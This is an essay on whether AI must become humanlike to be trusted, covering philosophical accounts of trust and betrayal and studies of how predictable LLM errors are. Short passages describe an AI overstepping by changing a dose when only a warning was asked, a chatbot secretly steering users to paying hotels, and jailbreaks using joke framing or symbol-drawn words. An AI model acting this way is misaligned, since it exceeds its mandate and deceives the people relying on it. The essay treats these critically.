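# Must AI Become More Humanlike Before It Can Be Trusted?

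## What trust means and four ways an AI can resemble a person

Researchers who study trust in artificial intelligence (AI) want to know when people depend on AI systems and when they ought to. They draw on older work in philosophy and sociology about trust between people, and in engineering psychology about trust in machines such as autopilots. One recurring proposal is that AI must become more humanlike before anyone can trust it. Some supporters want machines to make the kinds of mistakes that people make, while others want machines to reason with human concepts or care about what humans care about. Critics answer that a machine can be very unlike us and still deserve trust, and some of them see the difference as an advantage. Much of the dispute depends on which of several meanings of "trust" and "humanlike" a writer has in mind.

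### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A traveller with an early flight sets an alarm clock, asks a friend to telephone at five, and goes to sleep relying on both. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, whatever one thinks of its motives. Reliance does not require certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Trust* reports the philosopher Richard Holton's account, on which relying on something to happen only requires planning around the supposition that it will. The traveller may well doubt the clock, which is presumably why she also asked the friend.

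The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by how we react when let down. Someone who relies on an alarm clock will be annoyed if it stops in the night, but if she was relying on a friend to wake her and the friend couldn't be bothered to call, she has grounds to feel betrayed. Trust is reliance that leaves the person who trusts open to harm, and on many philosophical accounts that person also expects goodwill or commitment from the other party.

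Philosophers broadly agree that trusting someone means being vulnerable to them and relying on them to be able and willing to do something, but they disagree about where the willingness must come from. Baier holds that it must come from goodwill. Russell Hardin thought self-interest could be enough, if the trusted person wants to keep the relationship going and therefore takes the other's interests into account. Others look for a moral commitment. On "risk-assessment" views, we trust someone whenever we judge the risk of relying on them to be low, whatever their reasons for acting. Philosophers who hold such a view don't distinguish trust from reliance, so they have no grounds for denying that the traveller trusts her clock.

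Trustworthiness is the property of deserving trust. Trust is an attitude in one party and trustworthiness is a property of the other, so each can occur alone. The traveller may doubt her friend even if he is dependable, or trust him even if he is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when the person has good evidence for it, and well-grounded when the other party really is trustworthy. Trust can be justified without being well-grounded, because a friend with a spotless record may have recently stopped caring. People also usually trust someone to do something in particular. The traveller trusts her friend to make a telephone call but would not trust him to fly the plane.

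Engineers mean less by the word. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automatic systems, defines trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. This definition does not require goodwill. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour. The two usually go together, but an operator who trusts an automatic controller may still leave it off because she has no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An experimenter who records only how often people follow a machine's advice has therefore measured reliance and has to infer trust.

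*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) argues that trust always concerns a "contract", meaning whatever the user expects the system to do. Its example is software that scores loan applicants. The loan officer who uses it risks lending to an applicant with a good score who then defaults, while the applicant risks losing a loan she deserves. They can therefore trust or distrust the same software to do different things. If it never occurs to the officer that a score could be wrong, then on this account he does not trust the software, however faithfully he follows it, because he does not see himself as vulnerable.

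### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust matches how reliable a system is on the task at hand. Too much trust can lead to over-reliance, which engineers also call misuse, where people depend on a system more than its performance warrants. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite the pilots of an Airbus A320 who failed to take manual control even as the autopilot crashed the aircraft. Too little trust can lead to under-reliance, or disuse, where people reject help that would have benefited them, as some paper mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers.

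A design change that makes people trust a system more therefore improves calibration where they trusted the system too little, but worsens calibration where they already trusted it too much.

Lee and See say that trust has poor resolution when large differences in what machines can do produce only small differences in how much a person trusts them. For example, a user might trust a translation program that gets 99 sentences in 100 right only slightly more than one that gets 70 right. Lee and See use "specificity" to describe trust in particular functions of a machine rather than in the machine as a whole. A driver might trust her car to keep its lane on a motorway but take the wheel herself in town.

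An example from Jacovi and colleagues shows how much this level of detail matters. A program that sorts cases into two classes and gets half of them right is no better than a coin toss overall, but a user can still have good reason to trust some of its answers if its errors follow a pattern. Suppose it is more often right about some groups of loan applicants than about others. A user who learns this pattern can accept the answers for those groups and ignore the rest, even though the program's accuracy hasn't changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether users have access to the pattern that separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

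A user who judges a system well makes better use of it. But as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out, her judgment does not make the system any more accurate or robust.

### Four kinds of resemblance

We all have a lifetime's practice in judging when to rely on other people. We know roughly what tires a person out, which sums are hard, and what somebody sounds like when they are guessing. If an AI system were like a person, some of that practice might help us judge it too. But a system can resemble a person in at least four ways, and it can do so in some of them without the others.

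The first way an AI can resemble a person is in its errors. A system makes humanlike errors when it fails on the cases that most people also get wrong, such as optical illusions or trick questions. This is separate from how many errors it makes, since two systems that each answer nine questions in ten correctly may get entirely different questions wrong.

A system can also resemble people in the concepts and reasoning it uses to reach an answer. A review in Prospect of several books on AI describes image-recognition programs that correctly identify a picture of a puppy, then classify it as an ostrich after changes to the pixels that no human eye can detect. A person would not make this mistake, because people know what a puppy is and don't sort pictures by the statistics of their pixels. The distinction does not depend on those programs, which date from around 2019. The reviewer also explains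 that the purpose of humanlike reasoning is to make a machine work better, not to make it pass for a person.

An AI can also resemble a person in its motives, by aiming at what people aim at, to the extent that it has aims at all. An agent can understand a concept without being motivated by it. A swindler, for example, has to understand honesty rather well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), grants that an AI could likewise know what "helpfulness" or "honesty" means without being moved by either.

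The fourth way an AI can resemble a person is in its manner, which includes its voice, name, use of "I" and sympathetic phrases. A humanlike manner invites anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits such as feeling or intention to something that is not human. Designers can change manner much more easily than the other three, sometimes just by rewording a phrase. Lee and See mention studies in which software that used the phrase "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while software that used "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive ones. More recently, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, 2025) ran experiments in which they varied how humanlike a chatbot was and examined separately how much users anthropomorphised it and how much they trusted it.

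An AI can resemble a person in manner but not in the mistakes it makes. In an invented case, a clinic offers its patients a chatbot whose manner is very like a good doctor's. It greets them by name, asks how long the pain has lasted, says it understands their worry and uses the right medical terms. It correctly suggests a rare hormonal disorder that many doctors would have missed. An hour later, in the same calm tone, it recommends penicillin to a patient who mentioned a penicillin allergy two sentences earlier. Doctors make mistakes too, but they are more likely to miss a rare disease that looks like a common one. Hardly any attentive doctor would make the chatbot's mistake. A patient who has learned from years of consultations that a calm, fluent doctor is probably right will wrongly assume the same of the chatbot.

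An AI could also make humanlike errors without having a humanlike manner. For example, a program that only prints a single number beside an X-ray might misread the same X-rays that radiologists do.

Lee and See divide the information on which people can base their trust in a machine into three kinds: performance (roughly, what the machine does), process (how it does it) and purpose (what it is for). Errors belong under performance, reasoning under process and, more loosely, motives under purpose. Manner has no obvious place in the scheme. A friendly voice is part of how a machine presents itself, and good and bad machines can have the same voice.

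### The claim and the replies to it

The claim that AI must become more humanlike before it can be trusted has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, nobody can properly trust an AI system unless it resembles a person. In the weak form, resemblance makes trust easier to justify, but there may be other ways to justify it. Neither form implies that resemblance is sufficient for trust, which would be implausible because some people are untrustworthy. Each form can apply to any of the four kinds of resemblance, so there are eight claims to distinguish.

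| Resemblance in | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Nobody can trust a system that fails where people would not. | People can more easily foresee and catch mistakes of a kind they know. |
| Concepts and reasoning | Nobody can trust a system that lacks basic human concepts, such as cause and effect. | People can more easily question and correct a system that reasons as they do. |
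| Motives | Nobody can trust a powerful system that does not care about what people care about. | People can more easily predict an agent whose motives are like their own. |
| Manner | Nobody can trust a system that does not deal with them as a person would. | People can more easily work with a system that behaves in familiar ways. |

Real authors hold only some of these positions. On errors, the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders hold the weak form. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), they observe that society's existing methods for catching human mistakes would work on an AI that made humanlike ones.

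The strong form has well-known defenders on concepts and reasoning. In *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that developers must either build machines with a grasp of time, space and causality or greatly restrict what machines may do. In *Machines like us*, a book about giving machines common sense, Brachman and Levesque wrote that a trustworthy autonomous system must have reasons for what it does and be able to take advice. They think both depend on common sense.

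The strong form for motives arises in the debate about AI far more capable than any human. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares fear that such a system would have alien drives and act on them with disastrous results. *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, on the book's website, denies that training on human writing would give the system good drives. Carlsmith replies that a safe AI need not have especially humanlike motives, though he accepts the weak form because people find alien motives harder to predict.

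Fewer people openly argue for a humanlike manner. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report a widespread assumption that such a manner makes people trust a system more. Many who share this assumption consider the effect dangerous, because trust produced by a pleasant voice may have nothing to do with how well the system works.

Critics of the claim make two independent replies. One is that difference is useful, because a partner who thinks as we do will tend to share our blind spots. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* that designers should compensate for the limits of human thinking instead of treating it as the standard to copy. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* similarly assigns the AI to check for consistency and criticise plans, while people supply context and ethical judgement and carry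 the responsibility, which a machine cannot bear.

The other reply is that trust needs grounds other than resemblance. Jacovi and colleagues say a user may come to trust a system by following its reasoning or by observing how it behaves. A user who relies on observation needs good tests, but does not need the machine to be humanlike. Carlsmith's position on motives is similar, because he requires an AI to reject dangerous options in the situations it actually meets, whatever inner workings lead it to do so.

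Marcus and Davis partly accept this reply, even though they insist on human concepts. In a passage from their book *Rebooting AI* that The Economist printed as *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, they call for good engineering practice backed by law and industry standards. This includes backup systems, wide safety margins and stress tests like those car makers run. In the accompanying interview, Marcus calls validation the key to trustworthiness. He contrasts driverless cars, which companies could then put on the road more or less as they liked, with new drugs, which have to go through lengthy trials.

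## Whether only a humanlike agent can be trusted

Several philosophers think trust makes sense only towards somebody who could betray us. A car cannot betray anybody, so on their view a driverless car could pass every trial Marcus has in mind and still not be something anyone can trust. If they are right, the strong form of the claim about motives follows largely from the meaning of "trust", and no evidence of good performance could count against it.

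### The betrayal argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who trusts is open to betrayal, and not merely to disappointment.
2. Only a party that has goodwill or commitments, and can answer for them, can betray anyone.
3. Present AI systems have no goodwill, and no commitments that they can answer for.
4. People can therefore rely on present AI systems, but cannot trust them.

Step 1 restates Baier's distinction between trust and mere reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she shows that we can rely on a person without trusting them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting only on his habits. Baier also describes customers who have to keep buying from a shop after someone poisoned food on its shelves. They can rely on security guards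 to scare off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to keep him careful. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also expect him to want his customers unharmed.

Richard Holton's *Deciding to trust, coming to believe* (1994) helps explain why broken trust feels like betrayal. As the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen reports in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Holton thinks that we trust people from a "participant stance", in which we also praise them, blame them and hold them responsible. Someone can be furious with a broken vending machine without holding it responsible in this way.

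Baier would have put only "goodwill" in step 2. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor simply for her professionalism, without expecting goodwill. Nguyen says that most theorists have since given up Baier's emphasis on goodwill. Katherine Hawley, for example, holds that trusting someone means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to meet it. So the argument works against AI only if AI systems have neither goodwill nor commitments.

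The fullest case that only a humanlike agent can be trusted comes from the philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*. He grants that AI can be trusted on "rational" accounts, which treat trust as just a prediction that someone will perform, but he thinks these accounts describe reliance rather than trust. His example is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour, but if they know why he behaves well, they don't trust him and he cannot betray them. The example shows that accurate predictions are not enough for trust between people. Its implications for machines are less clear, because the employer has ill will that he might act on once the sanctions lapse, whereas a machine such as a lift has no will at all.

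Ryan gives two reasons for step 3. First, nothing matters to an AI system, so it cannot be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. Second, it is not an appropriate target for blame. He discusses an example in which the philosopher Herman Tavani imagines a robot chauffeur that refuses to drive through a red light, although Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down, but admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its program left it no freedom to do otherwise.

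Ryan limited his argument to "narrow" AI, systems built for specific tasks, because he considered anything more general speculative. That limit no longer fits the systems many people use, since a present-day chatbot can draft a contract, debug a program and discuss a divorce. But his reasons don't depend on how many tasks a system can do. The claim about blame still looks sound. A chatbot can produce the words "I promise to remind you", but if no reminder comes, people can hold only the company that runs it responsible. The claim that nothing matters to an AI is harder to check. Ryan bases it partly on the idea that any emotional reaction from an AI is a pre-defined, programmed response, which describes a scripted robot better than a system that learned from human writing.

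Even if all four steps hold, they don't show that a trustworthy party has to be humanlike. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who requires the trusted party to have a will but counts firms and government bodies as having one. A firm has no face and doesn't reason like any one person. The argument requires an agent who can answer to us, so it doesn't support the claims about humanlike errors, reasoning or manner. It does bear on motives, because it requires goodwill or commitment, but an agent could perhaps have these while being quite unlike us in other ways.

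### Two opposite uses of the argument

If trust requires goodwill or commitments, an engineer could read step 2 as a specification and try to build an AI that has them. Jones leaves room for this, writing that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". But the specification is demanding. Ryan says an AI would need an explicit capacity to be morally responsible for what people entrust to it, and the case of the sexist employer shows that good behaviour alone would not prove it had that capacity. Safety is a separate matter, because an AI might be harmless without being able to betray anybody.

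Others draw the opposite lesson, that people should stop talking about trusting AI. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Ryan quotes, wrote that "AI is not a thing to be trusted". She regards it as a set of software techniques that should make us and our institutions more trustworthy. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* likewise concludes that medical AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. Ryan criticises a group of experts advising the European Commission, who in 2019 called for the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it.

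Bryson also gives a reason not to attempt the engineer's project. She argues that if we hold an artefact responsible for actions we designed it to perform, we disown our responsibility for the design. Suppose a company sold an AI adviser that "accepted full responsibility" for its advice. A customer who lost her savings could not recover them from the adviser unless somebody had given it money of its own, and the company would have a strong incentive to blame the adviser. The four steps don't settle whether anyone should build a responsible machine. But as long as nobody knows how to hold software to account, it is safer to use the steps to direct trust at people.

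### Trust in ropes and phones

Nguyen accepts Baier's test for trust but rejects step 2, because he thinks objects can betray us too. Climbers speak of trusting a rope, and he quotes an earthquake survivor who felt betrayed by the ground. On his account, to trust something to do its job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will do its job and to deflect questions about whether it will.

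A nervous beginner halfway up a wall is relying on her rope to save her life, but on this account she doesn't yet trust it, because she keeps wondering whether it will hold. Nguyen describes a training method in which climbers repeatedly jump off a little above their last anchor point until falling bores them. They may have had good evidence about ropes before they started, but by the end they have stopped asking whether the rope will hold.

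Nguyen noticed the same thing about people after another driver swerved across a country highway and hit his car head-on. His opinion of the average driver did not change, and he relied on other drivers as much as before, but now he worried when he did.

Nguyen argues that an object could betray us because we build some objects into our own ways of thinking and acting. He is annoyed if a shelf collapses under his books, but he reacts much more sharply if his computer mouse starts to respond erratically, and that reaction is closer to what people feel when their own memory begins to fail. He does not claim that a mouse deserves moral criticism, and he allows that the reaction may only be to something close to betrayal. He also keeps trust in agents as a second form of trust. A defender of the argument can therefore write "moral betrayal" in steps 1 and 2 and limit the conclusion to trust in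 agents. This would show that one kind of trust is out of place with AI, but people would still have the other kind towards objects such as their phones.

It isn't obvious that people should trust software without questioning it. Jacovi and colleagues denied that a loan officer trusts his scoring software if it never occurs to him that a score could be wrong. For Nguyen, that officer may be a very good example of trust, but he may also be gullible, in the sense of being too quick to let outside things into his own thinking. Unlike a climbing rope, software can change after people have come to trust it, because the company behind it can alter how it works without telling anyone. A user who stopped checking a search engine's results last year may still not be checking them after the company has replaced half of the system.

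Other philosophers dispute step 1. *Hinge trust* (2025), which draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, describes a basic trust that we must have before we can form justified beliefs. This trust extends to our eyes and the objects around us, and the paper treats it as more primitive than reliance combined with a readiness to feel betrayed. Stout (2022), in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, argues that every betrayal is a breach of trust but not every breach is a betrayal. If so, the fact that a machine cannot betray us doesn't settle whether we can trust it. A defender of step 1 could still reply that trust requires a party capable of betrayal, even if many of that party's breaches of trust are not betrayals.

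### Trust in medical AI

Philosophers have argued fiercely over trust in medical AI. Some diagnostic systems reach their results in ways nobody can fully follow. According to *Misplaced Trust and Distrust* (Starke and Ienca, 2022), people in industry, policy and research have suggested trust as a way of dealing with these systems. *Intentional machines* (Starke, van den Brule and colleagues, 2021) defends this suggestion against the charges that we cannot trust medical AI and that it would be dangerous to do so.

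In the weaker sense that Starke and colleagues allow, we trust an AI program indirectly, because we trust the people who develop and regulate it. This reply does not challenge steps 1 and 2, and it avoids step 3 by attributing the goodwill and commitments to those people. But Bryson and Ryan also want trust to go to the people behind the program, so on this version the two sides disagree mainly about whether to call this "trust in AI".

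Trusting the makers is not enough. In *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, an interview study on diagnosing rare diseases, interviewees pointed out that people also need to trust the tools' performance. As Nguyen observes, a climber with an old rope is in the same position, because she cannot infer from the manufacturer's good intentions whether the rope is still sound after years of use.

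A bolder reply would attribute intentions to the machine itself. *The Embodied Hijack* discusses the "intentional stance", the practice of treating a system as an agent whenever doing so reliably predicts its behaviour. For example, a chess player may play better against a program by thinking "it wants my queen". The paper warns that such predictions become fragile when the system lacks the stability of a living body. Even successful predictions don't meet the requirement in step 2, because the program still cannot be held accountable for what it does.

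Some of what we mean by trust applies to machines whether or not they have goodwill. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports that experts agreed on a minimal definition of trusting an AI system as giving it discretionary power over a particular health care task. Baier had also tied trust to discretion. Her example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. Even if he means well, he has taken on more than the parents entrusted to him. An AI system that changed a patient's dose when the doctor had asked only for a warning would overstep in the same way, and the doctor could see this without deciding whether the system cared about the patient.

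### Trust in friends and trust in services

Schneier (2023), in *AI and Trust*, agrees that an AI cannot be our friend but denies that all trust resembles trust in a friend. He separates interpersonal trust, which rests on someone's intentions, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave reliably and predictably. We can trust a friend to take a package across town because of morals and reputation, whereas we can trust the Post Office to do it mainly because of laws and security technologies. Schneier says that when he flies, he trusts the airline to provide a trained and rested pilot more than he trusts the particular pilot.

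Step 1 is false of social trust, since a parcel can arrive late without anyone being betrayed. Baier would probably call much of social trust mere reliance. Schneier's example of social trust is an Uber ride, where constant surveillance and star ratings keep driver and passenger honest. This is close to Baier's example of relying without trusting, in which guards scare off poisoners. Schneier and Baier could agree on every fact about the ride and still disagree about whether to call it trust.

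Schneier's distinction matters more for what makes AI systems reliable. Laws work on human drivers partly because drivers fear prison. *Social vs. Interpersonal Trust and AV Safety* (2023), a blog post on self-driving cars, criticizes car companies for wanting the public to trust computer drivers as if they were superhuman people, although these drivers have no moral code and don't fear jail. A legislator who wants computer drivers to be careful therefore has to threaten the company. Schneier likewise concludes that governments should regulate the people and firms that control AI.

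He also thinks that firms profit when we confuse the two kinds of trust. A chatbot that talks like a friend may recommend a hotel because the hotel paid the company that made the chatbot. Even if all four steps are correct, a guest who finds out has grounds to feel betrayed by the company rather than the chatbot.

### What would follow in practice

Even if the betrayal argument succeeds, it doesn't give a hospital a reason to stop using a diagnostic program, because it often makes sense to rely on things we cannot trust. Ryan wants officials to drop the phrase "trustworthy AI" or replace it with "reliable AI". *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a review of the skills doctors need, reports a similar proposal that doctors should aim for "confidence" in AI, meaning a belief that what has happened before will happen again. A doctor who adopted this proposal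 would ask how well the program had worked on patients like hers, without asking whether it meant well.

The argument would have more effect on who takes the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine can learn, nobody has enough control over its actions to be fairly held responsible for them. Ryan replies that companies already have a duty to keep their products from harming people, and that a carmaker cannot blame an automated vehicle's autonomy for a crash caused by faulty software. Schneier would go further and give those who control AI assistants a legal duty to act in their users' interests, similar to the duty doctors and lawyers have to their patients and clients. Determining whether they had met that duty would then require audits and liability rules.

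Little would change for a patient in the consulting room. She could trust her doctor, who could rely on the program. If the program missed a tumour, she could still ask the doctor why they had relied on it in her case, and ask the manufacturer what it had known about such errors when it sold the program.

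## Whether people can foresee an AI's mistakes

The doctor in that consulting room could rely on the program without trusting it, but she would still want to know when to overrule it. She can't check all of a human colleague's work, but she has a fair idea of where he is likely to make mistakes, so she checks those parts, such as the scans he reads after a night shift. If she has no idea where the program is likely to make mistakes, she must either check everything, which defeats the purpose of having it, or accept mistakes she could have caught. This argument from predictability supports the weak form of the claim about errors, that people can more easily foresee and catch familiar kinds of mistakes.

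### What makes human mistakes predictable

In their January 2025 essay, Schneier and Sanders describe several patterns in human error. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, so someone who makes one calculus mistake usually makes others. They make more mistakes when tired or distracted. And someone who is bad at calculus will often answer a calculus question with "I don't know".

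Institutions have built checks around these habits. Casinos rotate their dealers because people who do the same task for too long start to make mistakes. Hospital staff mark the limb that needs surgery so that the surgeon operates on the right one, and they count the instruments so that none is left inside the patient. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records every transaction in two accounts, and the totals have to agree. A clerk who writes 540 instead of 450 in one account will probably write it correctly in the other, so the totals won't match. The method is much less useful when a clerk makes the same mistake in both accounts.

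Schneier and Sanders think large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, break these patterns. An LLM's mistakes come at seemingly random times and don't cluster around particular topics, so it might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. It also sounds just as confident when it is wrong. Even if a model correctly identifies what makes a product profitable, a company still has to worry that it will get wrong something as basic as what money is.

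According to *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed a related test, under which a machine may make mistakes that a person might make but must avoid ones that people would find absurd.

Kahneman's test concerns which mistakes we can accept, while Schneier and Sanders are more interested in which ones we can catch. Absurd mistakes fail the test, but they are often the easiest to catch. If a chatbot said that cabbages eat goats, any farmer would know it was wrong. A dose that is slightly too high passes the test, since a tired doctor might have prescribed it, but a pharmacist may miss it. The test makes most sense where nobody competent checks the output before it takes effect, as with a driverless car or a patient alone with a medical chatbot.

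### Two remedies

Schneier and Sanders suggest two lines of research without choosing between them. Developers could make AI more like us by training models to make more humanlike mistakes, or they could instead invent new checks for the mistakes that models actually make.

Developers already use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. Schneier and Sanders propose a similar method that would penalise a model more for mistakes people can't make sense of than for intelligible ones.

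One objection, from the marketing professor Blake McShane in Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human*, is that copying human errors is plainly bad if the goal is accuracy. He and two colleagues found that AI models, like many researchers, mistakenly treat results as black or white depending on which side of an arbitrary threshold they fall. A researcher who asked such a model to check her interpretation could get her own mistake back. Schneier and Sanders could answer that their penalty would change the mix of mistakes without adding any. But if training removes the strange mistakes and leaves the plausible ones, people may find the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

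Models already share some human weaknesses without special training, although the evidence is mixed. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites some studies in which models did not show certain human patterns of error, and others in which, like people, they reasoned better or worse depending on an argument's content. Schneier and Sanders mention that rewording a question can change a model's answer, much as rewording an opinion poll changes people's answers. Some tricks for getting a model to break its rules also work on people, such as pretending that the request is a joke. Other tricks would not fool a person. One group of researchers got answers to dangerous questions by drawing the words as pictures made of typed symbols.

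The other remedy Schneier and Sanders suggest is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different ways and combine the answers. Unlike a person, a machine won't get tired or annoyed and refuse to go on. They have less faith in asking a model to check its own work, which helps to an extent but may also produce a plausible-sounding defence of a ridiculous answer.

### How people generalise from one answer to the next

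Nobody can test a chatbot on every question in advance, so people try a few and guess how it will do on the others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the "human generalization function". It maps a question and the model's response, both of which a person has seen, to that person's belief that the model will answer another question correctly. We make the same kind of guess about people all the time. Someone who can answer college physics questions can presumably do elementary maths, but their answers tell us nothing about their knowledge of Japanese literature.

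A more capable model can serve its users worse than a less capable one if these guesses about it are wrong. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that does arithmetic perfectly and nothing else. A second model also does arithmetic perfectly and can solve multivariable calculus problems, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees the second model handle the advanced problems may give it all her maths. If she asks equal numbers of the three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong. A user who realises that the first model can only do arithmetic, and uses it only for that, will get no wrong answers.

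Vafa and colleagues used an online survey to collect 18,972 examples of how people generalise. A participant estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had responded to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, in subjects from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that were more likely to change it.

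People's revisions were fairly predictable. The researchers trained BERT, a small and already fairly old language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a method that used only whether the LLM had answered the earlier question correctly. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

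The researchers then used BERT as a stand-in for human users and compared its expectations with the real answers of eight LLMs. They scored each expectation as

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *b* is the user's belief that the answer will be right, *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. A cautious user has a high *α* and uses the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). If *α* is 1, she needs to be 50 per cent sure; if it is 99, she needs to be 99 per cent sure.

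With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 did best at the 50 per cent threshold, with 0.569. At 99 per cent it did worst, with 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca did best, with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. But the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is small, and the researchers estimated it from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The low scores of all eight models at the 99 per cent threshold are more striking. Nearly all the weight there falls on wrong answers, so these scores mean that the simulated users gave the models roughly a 60 per cent chance of being right on questions the models got wrong.

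The survey showed people only one answer before they revised their estimate. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year may guess much better, and the researchers expected people's generalisations to change with experience.

### Failures on easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) tested whether users can avoid an AI's mistakes by asking only easy questions. The researchers gave 32 models tasks involving addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, such as extracting the domain from an email address. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to fail it.

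The difficulty of a question for humans predicted the models' mistakes quite well. Models got fewer questions right as difficulty rose, which is evidence against the claim that their mistakes are spread evenly over everything they know. But they also failed at some very simple questions. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60 per cent correct at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, although it was almost perfect on the easier half of the science questions. Users who know which questions are hard can therefore tell where mistakes are more common, but they can't identify a level of difficulty below which it is safe to stop checking.

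Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who has watched a model correctly add 50-digit numbers. She would hardly expect it to fail at "Add 3913 and 92", and she might be even more baffled if it then got "3913 + 92 =" right.

They also counted how often models avoided answering. The early models did so often, usually by producing text that didn't answer anything. Developers then trained models to follow instructions and please human raters, and plausible wrong answers largely replaced these non-answers. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Models didn't avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, whereas a person who knew her limits would.

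Human checkers didn't make up for this. The people who judged the models' answers, mostly non-experts, often accepted wrong ones as correct. They were reliable only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, where anyone can verify an answer by looking at it.

These results count against a crude version of the first remedy, because if people reward answers that look good, training may produce mistakes that look good too. Zhou and colleagues suggest a more careful approach, in which developers collect data on which questions people find easy and which wrong answers they fail to notice, then train models to avoid mistakes on easy questions and mistakes that people would miss. This would make a model's mistakes easier to foresee without making it copy particular human mistakes.

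Both studies are now dated because the most capable model in either was GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Zhou and colleagues also left out models that use outside tools and "reasoning models", which work through a long series of steps before they answer. A model with a calculator should not fail to add 3913 and 92.

### Random and systematic mistakes in newer models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested reasoning models from 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini. They generally gave a model the same question at least 30 times, which let them split its error into two parts:

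error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, or how far its average answer is from the right one. Variance is the random part, or how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question 30 times, and the right answer is C. If it picks B every time, it has bias but no variance. If it picks C 20 times and B ten times, it has some of each. When we write each answer as a row of ones and zeros and measure squared distances, the error in this second case is 2/3, made up of 2/9 bias² and 4/9 variance. Hägele and colleagues call the fraction of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Here it is 2/3, and it can range from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance.

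They found that the random share grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might be because harder questions need more reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still had a larger random share, although they were about as accurate. Making models bigger didn't reliably reduce the random share. In the Qwen3 family, the larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the random share stayed the same or rose, though the data were rather noisy.

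A user can learn to expect a systematic mistake. Once she knows that the model always picks option B on a certain kind of question, she can stop asking it those questions. If the mistakes are random, she can learn how often they happen but not whether one is happening now. The measurements on long tasks therefore give some support to Schneier and Sanders's complaint about random errors.

Mistakes can vary randomly between attempts and still be more common in some subjects than others. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, a 2026 evaluation, the models got nearly every question right. Their mistakes were concentrated in questions that required Bayesian reasoning, such as revising the probability that someone carries a gene after a negative test, and questions about scientific knowledge that was still changing. A student might well struggle with the same questions.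 This evidence is limited, because it comes from a few mistakes on one multiple-choice test.

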